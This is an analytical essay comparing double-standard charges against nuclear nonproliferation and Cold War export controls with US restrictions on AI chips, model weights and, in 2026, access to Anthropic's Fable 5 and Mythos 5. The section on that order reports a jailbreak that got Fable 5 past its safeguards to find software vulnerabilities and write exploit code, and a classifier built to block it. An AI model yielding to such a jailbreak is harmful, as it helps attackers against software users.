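# Double-Standard Charges Against Nuclear Nonproliferation and Whether They Apply to Controls on AI

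## How the nuclear and Cold War controls divided states

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Countries that export nuclear technology also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on common rules for which countries they will sell the technology to. From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted what Western countries could sell to communist states. Critics have long called such controls a double standard, and some now say the same of restrictions on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

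### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the US, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it builds or tests afterwards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's account of its own origins describes India's 1974 test as an explosion by "a non-nuclear-weapon State". Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),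 which inspects nuclear sites.

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The ban on transfers therefore covers close allies too, but the ban on help covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, so one nuclear-weapon state may still assist another with its warheads. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid the ban by saying that its device is for a peaceful purpose such as digging canals. In return, Article V offered non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a charge that excluded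 the cost of research.

The legal position of the five nuclear-weapon states rests on the fact that no article forbids them to keep or enlarge their arsenals, though no article explicitly grants them a right to those arsenals either.

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, so long as they respect Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help others must do so with regard for the needs of developing areas. The article does not specify which technologies the right includes, and it does not mention uranium enrichment or the reprocessing of used fuel, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb.

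Under Article VI, each party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. This duty to negotiate applies to all parties, though few of them have nuclear arsenals. The article sets no deadline for eliminating weapons and no schedule of reductions, and it creates no inspectorate to check progress.

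### Safeguards

The treaty does provide inspectors to check the promises of the non-nuclear-weapon states. Article III requires each of these states to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Liou's *Legally bound*, a 2022 article for the IAEA, describes the standard form, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. A state with this agreement declares all its material, keeps its own system of accounts and admits the agency's inspectors. Finland brought the first such agreement into force in 1972. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples. States with little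 or no nuclear material can have a lighter arrangement.

The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Each has instead voluntarily offered a list of facilities from which the IAEA may choose some to inspect. The agency safeguards large amounts of plutonium in Britain under such an offer, but each state decides what goes on its list and may withdraw material as its agreement allows.

The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 show the difference. It applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them with comprehensive agreements. For 75 of these states, which also had an additional protocol, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For the five nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covered only material "in selected facilities", which had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, are outside the NPT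 and accept inspection only of the materials and facilities that their agreements name. Another three states, all non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT, had still not brought the required agreement into force.

Iran's case illustrates what "compulsory" means. Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state party to the NPT, suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the US struck its nuclear programme in June 2025. It later let inspectors into sites that had not been directly bombed, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. The agency's board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2026 and on 9 September voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report it to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Two months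 later, its foreign ministry said Iran was still committed to the treaty, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

The IAEA cannot force its way into a site. It can report a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran after a similar report in 2006. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and both hold vetoes in the Council, so the Arms Control Association thought action unlikely. By contrast, a nuclear-weapon state that had never offered a facility for inspection would not breach Article III.

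Article III also bars every party, nuclear-armed or not, from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of efforts to apply this clause consistently.

### Leaving the treaty, and staying outside it

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and state what the events are, but the article does not require anyone's approval. The article also provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

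North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT and carried it out, according to *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington. It joined in 1985 and gave notice on 10 January 2003, declaring that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it did not need to give notice again because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal on the last day of the notice period. NTI reports that the exit is generally dated to 10 April 2003. The withdrawal's legal validity is still disputed, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes North Korea in its count of 191 parties. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices since leaving, and in May 2026 its UN envoy repeated that the treaty does not bind it, Euronews (2026) reported.

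India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they don't break Article II by holding nuclear weapons. They could join today only as non-nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These three, North Korea and the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty make up the nine nuclear-armed states, though Israel has not officially confirmed that it has any warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the nine states' combined inventory at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The US and Russia together have about 83% of the deployable warheads, according to SIPRI figures reported by the German broadcaster DW.

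### The supplier groups

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in the mid-1970s, after India's explosion showed that a buyer could misuse nuclear technology meant for peaceful purposes. The first participants were the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. There are now 48, including all five nuclear-weapon states (China joined in 2004), but not India, Israel or Pakistan. The group has no treaty, secretariat or general budget. Its participants agree guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them through its own export controls, the laws that ban or license sales abroad. Guidelines from 1978 cover goods made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. These goods make up the "Trigger List", so called because selling them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. Participants are to supply them to a non-nuclear-weapon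 state only if it accepts safeguards on its whole nuclear programme, a condition the group waived for India in 2008. A second set of guidelines, from 1992, covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. The group does not vote on individual sales, but a government that refuses to sell one of these industrial goods notifies the others, and they consult it before approving the same transfer. The group's stated aim is to keep peaceful nuclear trade from contributing to weapons without hindering that trade unjustly.

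CoCom was also a group of supplier states, but it was aimed at a political adversary. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it as an informal body through which the US and its allies tried to coordinate controls on strategic exports to the communist world. It started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members (the US, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg). Eight more, including West Germany, Canada and Japan, had joined by 1953. Unbound Medicine's reference entry, *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*, also lists Spain and Australia, which brought the total to 17. The targets included the Soviet Union, its European allies and China. Members kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military potential, and any exception to the embargo needed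 the consent of all of them. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and quite possibly not on any written agreement. It closed on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the broader body that replaced it, members no longer thought an East-West division was the right basis for export controls once the Cold War had ended.

The NPT is a near-universal treaty that restricts states that have ratified it. The NSG is, and CoCom was, an agreement among suppliers about their own sales, and such agreements can affect a country that has signed nothing. Under the NSG's main rule, a non-nuclear-weapon state can qualify for supply by opening its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, whereas CoCom's restrictions depended on which side of the Cold War the buyer was on.

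| | NPT | NSG | CoCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 191 parties, counting North Korea | 48 supplier governments | 17 governments: the US and its allies |
| Targets | Non-nuclear-weapon parties (no acquisition); the five nuclear-weapon states (no transfer) | Buyers of nuclear and related industrial goods, above all states without full safeguards | Communist states |
| Stated purpose | Prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, share peaceful uses, pursue disarmament | Keep peaceful nuclear trade from contributing to weapons | Control strategic goods and technology going to the communist world |
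| Consent of the restricted | Yes, by ratification or accession, with a right to withdraw | Not needed for the rules to apply; outsiders may adopt the guidelines | None |

### Dual-use technology

A technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military ends, which makes it hard to restrict one use without the other. An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can, with further enrichment, make material for a bomb. The seller cannot see which use the buyer intends, and the buyer's intention may change after delivery. Before 1991 Iraq, a party to the NPT, bought industrial goods that the NSG's guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover, which led the group to draw up its second list. CoCom's members had little trouble agreeing to withhold munitions, and most of their work concerned the industrial list, which included jet engines,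 air traffic control equipment and computers. A government that wants to keep such goods out of weapons programmes can refuse to sell them, which also deprives civilian buyers, or it can sell them subject to promises and inspections and accept that some buyers will cheat. A rule that kept a computer from a Soviet missile laboratory would also keep it from a Soviet hospital unless every CoCom member agreed to an exception.

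## The restrictions placed on AI chips and models since 2022

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NPT. The restrictions that critics compare with the nuclear regime come almost entirely from the US government, through the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of dual-use goods. Most US controls on AI apply to computing hardware, and CoCom's industrial list also included computers.

### Why chips are a point of control

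To build an AI model, a developer first designs its architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an answer. An untrained model gives mostly meaningless answers. In training, the developer feeds it large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts numbers called weights, which determine how much each operation's result counts. Anyone who has the architecture and the finished weights can run the model.

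Governments can do little to keep model architectures secret, since developers often publish them and rivals can work them out. Training is harder to copy because it takes large clusters of specialised chips. Over a decade, leading developers raised the computing power used to train their biggest models by many orders of magnitude. A government could therefore limit the spread of advanced AI by controlling the chips that training requires and the weights it produces, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

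Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical goods that someone has to manufacture and ship, and a large cluster needs thousands of them. Weights are a file that a thief or an employee can copy. But chips, like enrichment plants, can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. A cluster that trains a model to design medicines can also train one to design nerve agents. The bureau thought AI models could widen access to health care and education, and also help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

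### The chip rules on China

The first controls date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated them a year later. The 2022 controls required a licence to send China advanced computing chips or the equipment for making them. The restriction on equipment made it harder for Chinese firms to produce substitutes.

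The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was concerned about foreign military and intelligence services, which it had concluded would use AI to make faster military decisions, run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and monitor citizens without regard for human rights. The licence requirement also covered civilian buyers in China, and officials reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls since 2022 as part of a wider effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, military or civilian.

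In October 2023 the bureau revised the technical thresholds and extended the controls to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several states in Central Asia. One reason was the worry that chips would pass through these countries to China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A state could now come under the controls because of where its imports might end up, regardless of what it did with AI. The bureau also began to require a licence for sales to buyers anywhere in the world if they were acting for a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran.

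### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the bureau issued a week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, came closest to the NPT in sorting all states into classes. It required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced models, to any country, but relaxed that requirement for some countries. The control on weights covered only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

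| Tier | States | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no restrictions | Companies based there could receive them under strict security standards |
| Middle tier | About 120, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil and Saudi Arabia | Small orders without a licence, quotas above that, and a ceiling on the largest data centres | Companies based there could not receive them |
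| Arms-embargoed | Including China, Russia and Iran | Already barred | Nobody could store them there |

The middle tier's quotas were measured in Nvidia H100 chips. A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the US. Large cloud companies could exceed these caps by meeting security and reporting standards, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power in middle-tier countries overall and no more than 7% in any one of them. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so the national cap would have left most countries plenty of room. India was an exception because its size made it likely to reach the cap quickly.

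India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the top tier. The framework offered governments a way to raise their quotas but no stated way to change tier. The Carnegie Endowment recommended adding one, partly to counter the impression that the policy was meant to permanently exclude the Global South. The tiers were still less rigid than the NPT's classes. Creating a sixth nuclear-weapon state would require amending the treaty, while the Commerce Department could have moved India up by changing its own list.

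The bureau said the framework was needed because chips and models sent abroad might reach hostile states through theft or resale, and because US national security required the country to keep its technological lead in the AI industry. Defenders of the framework therefore cannot say that preserving an American advantage was only a side effect.

No exporter ever had to comply with the quotas. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, now under Donald Trump, announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The industry and several US partners had also protested against it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the bureau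 removed most of it on 19 November 2026.

### What replaced it

The Trump administration kept the older controls on arms-embargoed countries and then changed them piece by piece, rather than replacing the framework with another worldwide system of tiers. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200.

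The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in another country's data centre. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around the existing restrictions by renting chips. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

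The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units on the bureau's measure of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach it. After delivery, an owner who starts renting the chips to such customers above the threshold also needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

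The bureau also added a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. India is not among the five. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption may reflect a judgement that American companies are less likely to divert chips, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

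The Carnegie Endowment had predicted something like this in 2025. It noted that smuggling had emerged in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Gulf and Central Asia. It expected further controls to move the trade again, perhaps to India or Latin America, so Washington would have to keep adding countries to the controls. The November rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

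### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, US export controls fell mainly on chips and other hardware, as Martin noted in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026). That changed with two products from Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 had fewer because its users needed it to find weaknesses in software they were defending.

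At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Under export law, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order applied to a visiting British engineer in Anthropic's office as well as to a user in Beijing. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

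Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- The department's regulations let it inform a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The department usually keeps these letters private.

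Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn and based on a copy of the letter. He did not say what those users would do with the models. Anthropic understood that the government had a more specific worry about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

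The order matched neither concern well. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order left US citizens free to use the model. The danger from Chinese or Russian intelligence does not explain a ban on Canadians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military intelligence power against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. A hostile service can operate through people of any nationality, as the department might have answered, but that argument would apply to American front companies too.

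The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Before the release, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same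 standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Anthropic later tested whether several weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, keeping Fable 5 from China would not have denied Chinese hackers this particular ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its claim covered only what the reported technique had unlocked. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other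 model, so the government had grounds to worry about what a more serious jailbreak would unlock.

Some observers suspected that the order was motivated instead by an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. But Anthropic was not the only company to face pressure. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though only Anthropic received an order.

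### How the order ended

The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. The waiver covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 remained under the order until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic continued to talk with the government about access for its foreign partners.

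In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to those of nuclear weapons.

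The department may not have had the power to issue the order. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, which is that access could in time amount to a transfer of the technology through distillation, where a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department had none. One of Anthropic's customers,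 a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

### Who decides over chips, weights and use

A government can try to control chips, weights or the use of a finished model, and different people make the decision in each case.

The US Commerce Department decides which chip exports to allow, including exports of many chips made abroad with US technology. Its control depends partly on Japan and the Netherlands, which also supply chip-making equipment and have cooperated in restricting sales to China. They could withdraw that cooperation, which gives them some influence over US policy, while Indonesia and Brazil have no comparable leverage.

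The developer of a model initially decides whether to keep its weights on its own servers, share them with a partner or publish them for anyone to download. The Diffusion Framework added an entry for weights to the US control list, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026. Giving weights to a foreigner would probably count as a release of technology, so the department has a better legal case for stopping a private transfer of weights than for stopping the use of a model. Once a developer has published its weights, no government can recall the copies.

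The developer also decides who may use a model that runs on its own servers, unless a government overrules it. In the Anthropic case, a single department did so. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. In OpenAI's case, the company limited the release and gave the government the names of the partners it had chosen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The November 2026 rule does not settle who should decide, because it covers rented chips and not access to a model.

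A country keeps the chips it has already imported when the rules change, even if its data centres now need a licence to serve certain customers. If its companies rely on access to an American model, it has nothing left when that access ends. Foreign users of Fable 5 lost the model within hours, whereas the NPT requires a state to give three months' notice before withdrawing.

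## Six different complaints called a double standard

Critics of nuclear controls use the phrase "double standard" for several different complaints. Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, applies it to the NPT's division of states into nuclear haves and have-nots. Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, applies it to nuclear-weapon states that insist on everyone else's compliance whether or not they honour their own duty to pursue disarmament. Of these two complaints, only Doyle's depends on the NPT having a disarmament provision.

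Six charges come up regularly in arguments over nuclear and Cold War controls. Each depends on a different premise and calls for a different remedy.

| Charge | Claim | Premise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | The rule treats states differently without a relevant difference between them | The two groups do not differ in any way that matters to the rule's purpose | One rule for all, whether it permits or forbids |
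| Broken bargain | The privileged states have not delivered what they promised in exchange for others' restraint | They made such a promise, and could have kept it but did not | Keep the promise, or release the other side from its own |
| Entrenchment | The control protects the lead or the profits of those who impose it | The advantage goes beyond what the control's safety purpose requires | Remove the advantage or share it |
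| Selective exception | Those in charge waive the rule for friends and enforce it against others | The favoured state's case is no better than that of the states refused | Enforce the rule on everyone, or open the waiver to all who meet stated conditions |
| No voice | Those bound by the rule had no real part in making it | They could neither shape the rule nor refuse it | Give them a say, even if the rule then stays the same |
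| Hypocrisy | Those who demand restraint do what they condemn, and so lack the standing to demand it | The critic's own conduct breaks the norm that the critic appeals to | Stop the conduct, or stop the criticism |

### Telling the charges apart

An invented example shows that each charge can hold while the other five fail. Ten towns share a lake that motorboats would pollute, and no town has a boat yet. All ten vote to let only the towns whose names begin with A to E buy one. Every town had a say, and none has a lead to protect or a promise to break. But a town's name has nothing to do with pollution, so the rule treats the towns unequally without a relevant difference between them.

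Suppose instead that they allow a boat only to the town with the hospital, which uses it as an ambulance. Having the hospital is a relevant difference between the towns. In exchange for the boat, the town promised to clean its neighbours' beaches, but it never has. The neighbours can complain of a broken bargain but not of unequal treatment.

Entrenchment can occur even under a rule that applies to everybody. Suppose the towns around a lake vote to require a filter on every boat engine. A speed limit would have kept the lake just as clean, but nobody thought to suggest one. The town that proposed the rule fits filters to its own boats too, but it owns the only filter factory and makes money from the filters the other towns have to buy.

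A selective exception would arise if the towns banned motorboats outright and elected a warden who fined every offender except the town where her brother is mayor. The rule is equal, but she applies it unfairly. Now suppose a county council, on which no town has a seat, had imposed the same ban and enforced it evenly, including on its own members. The towns could complain only that they had no voice, and they might well have chosen the same rule themselves. A hypocrite would be a mayor who gives speeches against taking motorboats out at night and then does it himself. If an honest warden fines him like anyone else, his hypocrisy doesn't make the ban or the fines less fair.

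### Why the remedies conflict

People who agree that the NPT is a double standard may want opposite things done about it. If one group may have something and another may not, a government can make them equal by giving it to both or to neither. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), in which a man objected that Congress had let women draw a full spouse's pension benefit on easier terms than men. Under the statute, if a court struck down the easier terms, nobody would get them, so he would gain no money by winning. The Court ruled against him, but it heard his case because taking a benefit from the favoured group is also a way to treat people equally. It noted that courts ordinarily prefer to extend the benefit to those left out. That preference is sensible for pensions, but it would be terrible to extend nuclear weapons to the states that lack them.

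Governments have argued for ending the double standard both by abolishing nuclear weapons and by spreading them. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, describes the preferences behind what he calls the argument from consistency: it would be best if nobody had nuclear weapons, second best if everybody did, and worst if your rivals had them and you did not. In 2009, after its second nuclear test, North Korea told a UN committee that it wanted to eliminate all nuclear weapons. China, soon after its first test in 1964, proposed to help Indonesia acquire them. Mao Zedong complained to an Indonesian delegation that two big countries wanted a monopoly.

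Bass thinks the argument fails as a reason to arm more states. If having the bomb is wrong, one state having it does not entitle another to do the same. Many societies restrict dangerous things, and one person buying a flamethrower is no reason for the neighbours to buy one too. A bomb may also leave a country worse off. If the US and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in the Cuban missile crisis, people elsewhere would not have complained about lacking the bomb, even if the two had denied it to them for racist reasons. These objections do not weaken the case for disarming everyone, and Bass holds that much of the argument against new arsenals also counts against the existing ones.

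The other charges call for different remedies, some of which conflict. Strict enforcement would end a selective exception, but if nuclear suppliers withdrew the waiver they gave India, the NPT would remain as unequal as before. Pakistan instead asked for a waiver of its own. The nuclear-weapon states could repair a broken bargain by disarming, which would also reduce the inequality. If they refuse, the remaining remedy is to release other states from their promises, but strict enforcement would rule that out. Sharing enrichment technology would answer the entrenchment charge, but it would also give more states the means to make bomb material. A conference with a vote for every state might reaffirm the present rule or adopt a laxer one.

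### Four grievances against the treaty

Tannenwald defines justice as the equitable sharing of benefits and burdens, and fairness as treating like cases alike, without bias. By these definitions, unequal treatment and selective exceptions are failures of fairness, while broken bargains and entrenchment mostly concern justice. The no-voice charge fits neither definition, since a dictator could impose a rule that shares benefits and burdens equitably and treats like cases alike. Tannenwald uses "procedural justice" for the complaint that inspection and enforcement fall mainly on non-nuclear states, which concerns what the rules require rather than who wrote them. Hypocrisy also fits neither definition, because it is a fault in the critic.

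Tannenwald, who thinks unfairness erodes the treaty, accepts that a rule may be unequal if the inequality has a "principled basis." For the NPT, that basis is the exchange of restraint for eventual disarmament. The unequal-treatment charge then depends on the broken-bargain charge, because if the five nuclear-weapon states never mean to disarm, nothing justifies their status. Doyle similarly argues that governments accepted the norm against proliferation because they expected disarmament, so disregard for the disarmament norm weakens both norms. A defender of the treaty could separate the two charges by justifying the inequality on other grounds, such as the danger of adding more nuclear-armed states, which does not depend on anyone's promise.

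Tannenwald lists four grievances of the non-nuclear states, some of which combine several charges. One is unequal access to the security that deterrence provides. Some states have nuclear weapons, NATO members can rely on an ally's, and the rest have to trust in law and norms. When this complaint is about the five nuclear-weapon states, it is the unequal-treatment charge. That charge does not cover the gap between a NATO member relying on an ally's weapons and a state outside the alliance, because the NPT gives both the same duties and the difference in protection comes from the alliance.

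Non-nuclear states also object that the treaty provides for inspectors to verify nonproliferation but not disarmament, and that the nuclear powers reject proposals to add them. The lack of disarmament inspections is also unequal treatment, and it makes it harder to establish whether the nuclear powers have broken their side of the bargain. It does not prove that they have, because they could keep their promise without being inspected.

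One complaint of unequal treatment is that safeguards are compulsory for non-nuclear states but voluntary for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. A defender can argue that the difference is relevant because inspectors look for material diverted to weapons, and the five may lawfully have weapons. The charge that the rules entrench the advantages of the five may be stronger here. Inspections cost money and can expose commercial secrets, so the exemption may favour their nuclear industries.

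The remaining grievance concerns the right to peaceful technology. Many arms-control experts want more states to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, and to buy from international fuel banks instead. Tannenwald writes that to non-nuclear states this looks like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them". This is the entrenchment charge, and also the broken-bargain charge if Article IV promised them these technologies. South Korea complained more narrowly that the US let Japan enrich and reprocess but would not let South Korea do so, though both are close allies. This is a selective-exception charge, which the US could in principle have met by relaxing its policy towards South Korea or tightening it towards Japan.

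### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

Critics of the nuclear powers also often allege hypocrisy, which is not among the four grievances. In *Nuclear weapons must be eradicated for all our sakes*, the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu asked what "standing" Israel, with its own arsenal, had to urge Iran not to acquire the bomb. Bass reports that Iran's government complained in 2005 that the US, the only country to have used nuclear weapons, had become "the prime preacher in the nuclear field".

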